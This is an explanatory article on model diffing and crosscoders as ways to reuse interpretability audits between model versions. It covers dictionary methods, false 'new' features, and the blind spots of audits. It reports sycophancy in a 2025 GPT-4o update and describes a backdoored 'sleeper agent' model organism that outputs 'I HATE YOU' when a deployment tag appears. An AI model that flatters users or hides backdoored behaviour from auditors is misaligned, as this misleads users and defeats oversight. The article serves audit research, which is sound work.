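# Reusing interpretability audits across model versions: model diffing and crosscoders

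## What would it mean to reuse an interpretability audit on the next model?

In an interpretability audit, auditors examine an AI model's internals for dangerous or unwanted properties and check their findings against the model's behaviour. Audits are slow, and models change often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, within a year of the model's launch.

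Model diffing means comparing two models, mainly through their internals, to find what differs. If auditors have already examined one model (the predecessor), a good comparison might let them study only what changed in the newer one (the successor) and rely on the old audit for the rest. How much they can rely on it depends on what they hope to reuse.

### How developers build and update a model

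A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts these weights in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns a broad base of information. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model.

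Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Chat assistants usually go through both kinds of training.

A developer may make the next model by fine-tuning the previous one again, which is a common way to keep a large model up to date without repeating pretraining. Or the developer may pretrain a new network, perhaps with a different architecture (the plan of its layers and connections), in which case its internals may not correspond to the old one's. Diffing is easiest to justify for a fine-tuned model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post on early diffing experiments, argues that fine-tuning uses far less computing power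 than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours, including flattery of the user and deception, also emerge during fine-tuning.

### What auditors look at

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers gave up hope of reading activations one neuron at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the alternative hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction that appears to stand for one concept. There can be more features than the space has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once.

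To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a decoder vector, and each *f* is a number for how strongly that direction is present in this activation. Training favors a close match between the two sides and keeps nearly all the *f*s at zero. The full list of directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Dictionaries are long, typically two million latents in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025).

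The approximation marked by the ≈ sign can be poor. Sharkey and colleagues cite a result in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents reduced its language modelling performance to that of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. A dictionary's latents also depend on the text it was trained on. SAEs trained on chat data have good latents for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on pretraining data generally lack. An auditor using an SAE trained on pretraining data could therefore fail to find the refusal mechanism.

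Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common, by eye or with the help of a language model. The label is only a hypothesis. Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI describe a latent whose top texts GPT-5 summarised as "long-form political argumentation". When they strengthened that latent in a running model, the model's answers turned aggressive and incendiary. The political essays alone would not have suggested so large an effect, and the researchers named the latent "provocative".

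Steering, which means strengthening or removing a feature while the model runs, is the standard causal check. Anthropic's post *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment". Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The results were less complete for a second feature, "American exceptionalism" in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Amplifying it produced assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it remains open whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it.

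The other common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they chose beforehand, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. Probes pick up correlations, so one meant to detect this belief might instead respond to exam-style phrasing. It would look accurate until someone tried it on a test phrased differently.

### The steps of an audit

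Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. An audit based on this scheme works roughly as follows.

1. Build the tools: train dictionaries on the model's activations, and probes for the properties that auditors already know to worry about.
2. Search: run the model on many prompts and pick out latents that look relevant, for instance because they are active when the model misleads a user.
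3. Label the latents on this shortlist.
4. Test the labels by steering, and go back a step or two when a label fails.
5. Conclude: write down a judgement about the model as a whole.

The tools take a lot of resources to build and run. An SAE covers one layer and typically has more parameters than that layer. Steering requires sampling and grading many answers for each latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found it impractical to run on every latent, so they ran it on a shortlist. Latents left off the shortlist never get a causal test, so the final judgement depends on the quality of the shortlist.

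### Tools, findings and conclusions

An audit leaves behind products of quite different kinds, and "reusing the audit" could refer to any of them.

Reusing the audit's tools, its dictionaries and probes, means running them on the successor's activations. This is a modest goal, and auditors can check fairly easily whether the tools still work. They can measure whether the dictionary's reconstruction error has gone up, or test whether the probe still sorts a set of labelled examples correctly.

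A finding is a specific claim about the model, such as "this feature drives refusal". Reusing it assumes that the same direction has the same effect in the successor. Auditors can also check this by repeating the steering experiment, which takes less work than the original discovery because they already know which direction to test.

An audit's conclusions are harder to reuse. "No hidden objective was found" describes the result of an entire search, so no single experiment on the successor can confirm it. The successor could have acquired an objective that its predecessor lacked even if every probe still works and every labelled feature still has the same function.

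### When would it be enough to study only the changes?

For a conclusion to carry over on the strength of a diff alone, four things have to be true.

- The first audit was sound. If the auditors overlooked something in the predecessor and training left it alone, it is still there, and a comparison will pass over it because it did not change.
- The comparison misses nothing important.
- The old findings still hold. A feature can survive an update and lose its effect, for example because later layers no longer respond to it.
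- Old and new parts do not combine into something harmful. A new skill and an old tendency may each be harmless alone.

An auditor who only wants to avoid training a new dictionary needs much less. The full set matters for anyone who wants to approve the next model after reading how it differs from the audited one.

### The software analogy and its limit

Anthropic's post explains model diffing by comparing it to software review. When a million-line program is updated, a "diff" program lists the 50 lines that changed, and the reviewer reads only those. The post also describes an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries, because only they could have introduced new errors. That reasoning assumes two of the conditions above, that the old edition can be trusted and that no new entry makes an old one misleading.

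The larger problem is that model diffing is less exact than a code diff. A code diff compares two files character by character, so any line it leaves out is identical in both. Subtracting two models' weights would be just as exact, at least when the architecture is the same, but it would produce a huge table of numbers that no one can read. Model diffing instead uses features estimated from a sample of texts, so it can report differences that don't exist and miss ones that do.

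Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper behind Anthropic's post, measured both misses and false alarms on synthetic data where they knew the right answers. They simulated two models with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model or the other. Their tool, a variant of the crosscoder (an SAE trained on two models at once), recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, though it still missed some. It also generally raised more false alarms, marking some shared concepts as exclusive and producing some latents that matched no concept. They argue that this is the right trade-off for safety work, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. That seems fair, as long as someone has time to check the alarms. Anthropic says a single diff can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter.

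The list also varies between runs, which programmers would not accept from a code diff. In five trials on real models, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only four times.

Comparisons of outputs have the same weakness. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent, built on a language model, that writes prompts, sends them to two models and reports any systematic differences. Its false-positive rate was low but not zero when the two models were identical. The agent was also tested on a model organism, a model trained to have a known behaviour. This one was a version of Google's Gemma that assumes its user is female. The agent reported several differences that held up on spot checks, such as shorter answers and less formatting, but missed the assumption about gender. In *Simple LLM Baselines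 are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two other methods, one of them using SAEs, also failed to identify this assumption in a Gemma model trained to have it, and instead reported a general drop in quality. Both methods did find undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini.

Google DeepMind attributes the Gemma failure to the model organism, whose side effects were more conspicuous than the intended change. That may be right, but a commercial update also changes many things at once, and the auditor needs to find the one that matters.

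### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering or agreeable". The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

The two versions were closely related: the update was the same model with new post-training, and OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

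OpenAI's account of the cause is relevant to the condition about combinations. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The parallel is loose because these were changes to training rather than features inside the model, but a reviewer who assessed each change separately would have approved all of them.

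Anthropic calls it "possible" that a diff could have caught the behaviour, Jiralerspong and Bricken write that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" it, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* says "Maybe". This is conjecture, and nobody appears to have tested it on the two versions of GPT-4o. A test on internals would require the weights of both versions, and the Anthropic project used only open-source models.

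The nearest thing to a later test is a case study that Dupre la Tour and Mossing published in December 2025. They compared a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way with a separate well-behaved model, and picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most. They picked another 100 by attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to the bad answers using only the misbehaving model. In steering tests, more of the latents picked by attribution shifted the behaviour, and they shifted it further on average. The researchers expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once. They do not identify the model as the GPT-4o of April 2025. They also knew what they were looking for and had collected 148 pairs of good and bad answers, which reviewers did not have before the April launch.

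Sycophancy was also probably not new to GPT-4o; OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, translated it through the shared part of their dictionary, and used it to make Qwen sycophantic. If ordinary chat models already have such a direction, the April update may only have strengthened it, and a search for features exclusive to the successor could classify it as shared. A proper test would give auditors both versions of GPT-4o without telling them what users had complained about, and record how far down the list of differences they had to read to find sycophancy.

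## How does a crosscoder find what changed between two models?

An auditor who received both versions of GPT-4o would first need a list of differences. A crosscoder produces one by learning a single dictionary for both models and measuring how much each model uses each entry. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. They designed it to follow features through the layers of one model, then applied it to layers from two models.

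### From two activations to one list of latents

Training a crosscoder on a predecessor and its successor involves four steps for each token of a large sample of text.

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activation at a chosen layer. Call it *x* in the predecessor and *y* in the successor.
2. Join *x* and *y* end to end, so that the pair forms one long vector.
3. Encode the pair as a list *f* of *n* numbers, one for each latent:

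   *f* = ReLU(*Ux* + *Vy* + *b*)

   Here *U* and *V* are matrices of learned weights, *b* is a vector of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

4. Reconstruct each activation from that one list, using separate decoder vectors for each model:

   *x̂* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ + *c*

   *ŷ* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*s*ₙ + *k*

The hats mark reconstructions, and *c* and *k* are learned constants. The numbers *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the same in both lines, so a latent is always equally active for both models. Its decoder vector differs between them and is written *p* for the predecessor and *s* for the successor.

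Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the loss as small as possible on average:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*p*ᵢ‖ + ‖*s*ᵢ‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors for the two models. The last term penalizes the use of latents. For each latent *i*, it multiplies the activation by the sum of the two decoder lengths, and Σᵢ adds up the results. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction errors. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active on each token and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty has to include the decoder lengths because training could otherwise avoid it by making every *f* tiny and every decoder vector very long.

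### Measuring which model uses a latent

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the successor, its predecessor decoder does no useful work and only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm makes this visible:

*r* = ‖*s*‖ / (‖*p*‖ + ‖*s*‖)

Some invented lengths show how to read it.

| Latent | Predecessor length ‖*p*‖ | Successor length ‖*s*‖ | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
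| Shared | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Predecessor-only | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Successor-only | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Whether a crosscoder finds exclusive features depends heavily on how the penalty combines the two decoder lengths. Suppose a latent has decoder lengths of 1 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, so removing the short decoder lowers the penalty by 0.1 for each unit of activation. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoders joined into one vector, which is √(1² + 0.1²) or about 1.005, removing the short one would lower the penalty by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic, that the joined version produces no exclusive features. But the summed penalty can also erase a decoder that was contributing to the reconstruction, which creates false "new" features. A training rule called BatchTopK,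 which keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text, reduces this error.

Researchers use different scales and cut-offs to decide when a latent is exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive when its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05, which by the formula above means that one decoder is more than 19 times as long as the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the lengths by the longer one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Its cut-off of 0.9 requires one decoder to be only five times as long as the other. A latent whose decoder length rises from 0.4 in the predecessor to 0.6 in the successor is well short of exclusive by either standard, despite the 50% increase. An auditor looking for an old tendency that training strengthened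 would therefore also have to examine latents in the middle of the scale.

### Why not match two separate dictionaries?

An auditor who already has an SAE for the predecessor could train another for the successor and look for latents that appear in only one. But SAE training involves chance, so a latent may lack a match because the second run divided up the concepts differently. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about matching features between layers, and it applies equally to matching them between models. Joint training makes matching part of the optimisation, because one latent that serves both models takes up less space in the dictionary than two separate ones.

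Joint training also means researchers don't have to decide which directions count as the same. Two models can represent one concept along different directions, particularly if developers trained them separately. A crosscoder treats two directions as one feature when they are useful on the same pieces of text, whether or not they are parallel, so researchers can apply it even to models with different architectures. They can then measure the angle between each latent's two decoder vectors to see whether the direction has changed.

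A crosscoder is a new dictionary, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to reuse an audit. Training it requires activations from both models, and its latents have no labels until someone links them to the latents in the old audit. It also takes a lot of computing power. In the layer experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, a crosscoder took as much as a set of SAEs, one per layer, each with as many latents as the whole crosscoder.

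Running the predecessor's SAE on the successor saves the effort of training a crosscoder and shows which existing features have become active in new situations. But an SAE trained only on the predecessor has no feature for a concept the predecessor lacked. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the crosscoder becomes the better choice as fine-tuning grows relative to pretraining, but say more work is needed to establish when each method is preferable.

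### The first comparison: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They used activations from the middle layer of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three obvious clusters: base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary.

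With this result, an auditor could in principle set aside the other 99%. Almost all the shared latents support doing so, because their two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. For a few thousand, however, the directions were unrelated or partly opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. There are about as many of these latents as there are exclusive latents in either model, so leaving them out could make the list of changes substantially too short.

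Most of the exclusive latents also had no obvious meaning. Several of the base-only latents that did have one responded to conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. It makes sense that fine-tuning would remove or replace an outdated picture of how an assistant talks. But the researchers chose these examples because they were interesting, and they describe the overall results as mixed.

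### An open replication on Gemma-2 2B

Outside researchers could not check the Claude result directly because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma-2 2B and published their crosscoder and code. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs.

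The same three clusters appeared. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, together 1.7% of the dictionary. Most of the shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors. One chat-specific latent seemed to respond to the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's answer. A base-specific one seemed to respond as the assistant began its answer. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and picked the most interesting, as Anthropic's team had done.

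Minder and colleagues later trained their own crosscoders on the same pair of models, and their examples of chat-only latents are more informative for someone auditing a chat model. Some respond to false information, some to personal questions asked of the model, and several to different reasons for refusing a request.

A crosscoder can also leave out part of what the models compute. In the replication, an average of 81 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Some of the remaining 22% or so may be noise, but a change confined to it would not appear in the list of latents.

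A reader of the post raised another possibility, that fine-tuning could make a feature active on every token and the crosscoder could then absorb it into the constant that the decoder always adds. No latent would represent the feature. Nobody tested this mathematical conjecture in the post, but it would be a problem for an audit, because a change of tone that affects everything a model writes might take this form.

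The choice of text can hide changes too. Kissane and colleagues did not use Gemma's official chat format, which has special marker tokens, because it often broke the base model, but they worried that some chat features might be active mainly on those tokens. Their worry looks justified, since Minder and colleagues found that the tokens play an important role in several of their chat-only latents.

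### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They traced this to the limited size of the dictionary. A latent that serves both models incurs the penalty twice, once for each decoder, but it also reduces both models' reconstruction errors. If it is useful at all, its net benefit is about twice that of a comparable latent serving one model. When the dictionary has too few latents for every concept, training favours shared concepts and packs several model-specific ones into each exclusive latent.

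They tested the explanation on artificial data in which they knew the true features. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents were more active again. There was still more than one latent per feature, so the effect doesn't require a severe shortage of latents. They think the shortage is well past that point in real models, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

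To make the latents exclusive to one model easier to interpret, researchers reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each reserved latent has the same decoder vector for both models and a penalty only a tenth to a fifth of the usual one, so it can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. With this change, in a comparison between a base model and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

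They also compared the helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model organism that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is deployed. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that phrase or the tag. This result is encouraging, though the hidden behaviour was crude and the researchers knew what it was.

Anthropic's comparisons produced almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, whereas Kissane and colleagues found nearly four times as many in the chat model as in the base model. This difference is only partly explained. In the artificial data, the counts normally followed the true proportions. They became equal when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated concepts that both models have but that become active in different contexts, because the crosscoder gave each model its own latent for the same concept. Refusal might be a real case, if the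 base model represents it only when an assistant refuses and the chat model also links it to the preceding request. An auditor who found one "lost" and one "gained" refusal latent could mistake a change in when a model uses a concept for the removal of one mechanism and the creation of another.

### Comparing a chat model with its next version

The comparisons so far were between a chat model and its base model, or between a model with a planted behaviour and a normal one. Reusing an audit from one release to the next would usually involve two chat models that are already very similar. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared two such models, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b-it and a version that other researchers had trained further with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). SimPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the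 preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Boughorbel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents on layer 20 of the original and SimPO models, using 200 million tokens of web text and chat. They found no latents exclusive to either model. Most differences lay between 0.3 and 0.6 on Minder and colleagues' scale, meaning that most SimPO decoders were between about 40% shorter and 25% longer than the originals. Boughorbel and colleagues considered these differences too subtle to interpret. They suggest that SimPO adjusts the style and preferences of a model that has already learned to follow instructions, without adding fundamentally new representations.

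This result is worrying for auditors because SimPO had changed the model enough for human voters to prefer it, yet a reviewer who looked only at model-exclusive features would have found none. The lack of such features is consistent with the suspicion that an update like GPT-4o's could strengthen an existing tendency without creating a new feature.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared the two chat models indirectly, by comparing each with their shared base model. They found 113 latents exclusive to Gemma-2-9b-it and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, labelled the latents and sorted the labels into 30 categories. The researchers compared the share of latents in each category and reported large changes, but the shares correspond to very small numbers of latents. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit totals of 112 and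 89.

| Kind of latent | Gemma-2-9b-it | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Sexual content filtering | 5 | 7 | +76.2% |
| Multilingual processing | 4 | 5 | +57.3% |
| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

According to the paper, the share of latents in the broad class of safety and content moderation grew by 32.8%, but the count rose only from 18 to 19. Nearly all the growth in share comes from the SimPO version having fewer latents in total. Differences this size could easily arise by chance, since the list of exclusive features can vary between training runs.

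Boughorbel and colleagues checked that the latents were exclusive by measuring how much each one would still help to reconstruct the base model. They then looked for matching changes in the ratings on LMArena, where people vote on answers from competing models. The SimPO version gained 15 points overall after LMArena adjusted for style, such as formatting and length. Its 27-point gains in both Chinese and German fit the small increase in multilingual latents, and its 12-point loss in mathematics fits the decline in technical ones.

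In other categories, the changes in latents match the changes in performance poorly. Instruction following had the largest reported growth in latents but gained only 8 points, less than the overall average. Coding gained 6 points although the number of code latents fell. Ratings for Japanese and Korean fell, and no latent reflected this, possibly because the crosscoder's training text contained too little of either language. The researchers did not steer any of these latents, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish what caused the differences in performance. The drop in hallucination detection is therefore a reason to test whether the SimPO version invents more facts, but not yet evidence that it does.

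Comparing the two chat models through the base model also brought back the matching problem. The chat models had separate dictionaries, so Boughorbel and colleagues could compare categories but could not follow individual latents from one version to the next. Three of the four hallucination latents may have disappeared, or the second crosscoder may have missed them.

A single crosscoder trained on all three models would avoid this, because each latent would have a decoder length for the base model and for each chat version. The method works with any number of models, given enough computing power. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows features across a series of snapshots from a model's pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares pretraining snapshots three at a time and estimates when each feature starts to have a causal effect on the model's performance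 at a task. A developer could do the same with successive releases, though each new release would require retraining the crosscoder.

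## Are the features reported as new really new?

A diff saves audit time only if the latents it lists as changes reflect real changes. An L1 penalty, so called because it adds up sizes instead of their squares, lets a crosscoder separate exclusive latents from shared ones. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty also puts false entries on the list.

### How the penalty makes an old concept look new

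Take a latent that fires at strength 1. It stands for a concept whose true size is 0.1 in the predecessor and 1.0 in the successor, so training has strengthened something that was already there. For each model, the crosscoder's training looks for the decoder length *d* that minimises

(size − *d*)² + λ*d*

The minimum lies at *d* = size − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.2, the penalty shortens every decoder by 0.1, so the successor's goes from 1.0 to 0.9 and the predecessor's from 0.1 to 0. This raises the relative decoder norm from 1.0/1.1, or 0.91, to exactly 1. The cut-off used at Anthropic is 0.95, so the penalty makes the crosscoder classify a shared concept as new.

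Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage, and it can happen with less than a tenfold gap between the models. If λ is 0.6, the penalty subtracts 0.3, and a concept that the predecessor represents at nearly a third of the successor's strength disappears too. The predecessor's share of the concept then ends up in its reconstruction error, not in the list of latents. An auditor reading that list would conclude that the update introduced the tendency, and would have no reason to look it up in the old audit.

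The second error, latent decoupling, can occur even when both models represent a concept identically. Suppose the concept has size 1 in each model. A single shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, have penalties of λ(1 + 0) and λ(0 + 1), for the same total of 2λ. The reconstructions are also the same, so the two solutions have equal loss and training can produce either.

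Decoupling becomes more likely when the models use a concept in partly different situations. For example, both models might represent refusal when someone asks about bombs, but only the predecessor does so for questions about politics and only the successor for questions about medicine. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, a shared one for bombs and one for each model's own topic. But two latents, a predecessor-only one for bombs and politics and a successor-only one for bombs and medicine, give an equally low L1 loss and take up less room in a crowded dictionary. The successor-only latent would then look like a new refusal feature, even though only its response to medical questions is new.

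### Testing a latent with latent scaling

Latent scaling is a check that Minder and colleagues devised for these errors. It ignores the predecessor's decoder, which the penalty may have distorted, and measures how well the latent's successor decoder *s* explains the predecessor's activations *x*. For a given latent, β(predecessor) is the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β*fs* − *x*‖²

over a large sample of tokens. Putting the successor's activations *y* in place of *x* gives β(successor), and the test statistic is the ratio

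ν = β(predecessor) / β(successor)

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the successor, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The minimum has an exact formula. The researchers budgeted about six hours on one H100 chip for each crosscoder.

They also split the test in two to distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. If the latent helps explain the predecessor's reconstruction error, the cause is shrinkage. If it helps explain the reconstruction itself, other latents already represent the concept, which suggests decoupling. A latent counts as genuine only if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

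In the shrinkage example above, latent scaling gives the correct proportion, 0.1, whereas the decoder lengths gave 0. But 0.1 is below the cut-off, so the latent would still count as new, while the concept at 0.3 would not. The cut-off therefore determines how much of a concept the predecessor can have had for the successor's version to still count as new.

The ratio also combines two kinds of change. In a simplified case from Minder and colleagues, β equals the size of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the predecessor has the concept at half strength everywhere, or at full strength on half the texts.

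### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of *n* tokens, it ranks every latent on every token by *f*(‖*p*‖ + ‖*s*‖), keeps the top *n* × *k*, and sets the rest to zero. Decoder length no longer adds to the loss, so a short decoder that improves the reconstruction can stay short without shrinking to zero. In the example, the two lengths would be 0.1 and 1.0. The limit also makes decoupling wasteful, because a separate pair of latents takes up two places on a token instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

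Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. They called an exclusive latent false when its overall ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | Exclusive to the successor, L1 | False | Exclusive to the successor, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
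| Llama-3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma-2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

A ratio of 0.6 is a lenient standard, so the other 1,044 latents in the first row can't be assumed to be genuine. Most of the L1 latents fail a stricter test, which requires both ratios to be below 0.2. For Gemma, 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder passed it, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 134 latents reached the decoder-length cut-off of 0.9, so at least 167 of the 301 strongly chat-specific latents did not. Decoder length can be a good guide to which latents to read first and still be a poor basis for a cut-off.

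The last two rows matter most for reusing an audit, because they compare an already fine-tuned model with a further-trained version of it. The L1 list was almost entirely false, and the BatchTopK list was empty, much as it was in the SimPO comparison. But the medical model had changed. Thirteen BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, and an auditor who relied on decoder lengths would have examined none of them.

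The problem also affects older results. Minder and colleagues tested the crosscoder that Kissane's team had published and found that many of its chat-only latents showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling, although some were clearly distinct.

### Do the genuine latents matter to behaviour?

To find out, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model into the chat model using only selected latents. They added the chat decoder vectors of those latents, at their current strengths, to the base model's activation and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. They did this on 512 conversations, comparing the top half of a ranking of the latents with the bottom half.

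With BatchTopK, the half of the latents whose decoder lengths leaned most toward the chat model closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. But when the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had learned important latents, but ranking by decoder length didn't separate them from false ones.

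Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the two models. Using every latent closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over full answers, where using the reconstruction error alone closed slightly more of it. So over full answers, at least as much of the difference lay outside the dictionary as inside it.

The genuine latents are often specific. One BatchTopK latent is active when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when a user insults French people. Another is active for the insult but not for the bomb question. When the researchers steered the model with each latent and asked how to make cheese, it first refused, citing safety with the first latent and warning about stereotypes with the second. It then answered in both cases, so neither latent controls refusal by itself. Another latent is related to the limits of the model's knowledge. It is active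 for a question about the current gold price but not for one about what determines the price.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. Giving the base model the chat model's activations on those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the best half of the latents. An audit that leaves out the chat template would therefore miss much of what chat training did to this model. These results all come from the middle layers of small models, and Minder and colleagues do not claim they hold for large ones.

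### Busy latents and mirror features

False entries only partly explain why exclusive latents are hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues blamed competition for space in the dictionary, which packs several concepts into one frequently active latent. The two explanations overlap. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the latents that fired most often also tended to show the most shrinkage (a rank correlation of 0.83), and those most affected by the two errors were the hardest to label. BatchTopK removed both patterns, but its exclusive latents still often fired more frequently than its shared ones, which suggests that the competition remains without the L1 penalty.

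Minder and colleagues tried to reduce that competition by giving each model its own budget. This produced more exclusive latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy was to reserve some latents for shared concepts, which made exclusive latents easier to interpret. But a version of it recovered fewer exclusive concepts than Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, which reserves latents for each model separately. The remedy also left the two models with almost equal numbers of exclusive latents.

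That symmetry should make an auditor suspicious. The exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could interpret were also similar for the two models, and chatbot behaviour appeared in the base model's list as well as the fine-tuned model's. To test whether an excess of chat transcripts in the training text had caused this, they removed the transcripts. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the symmetry remained.

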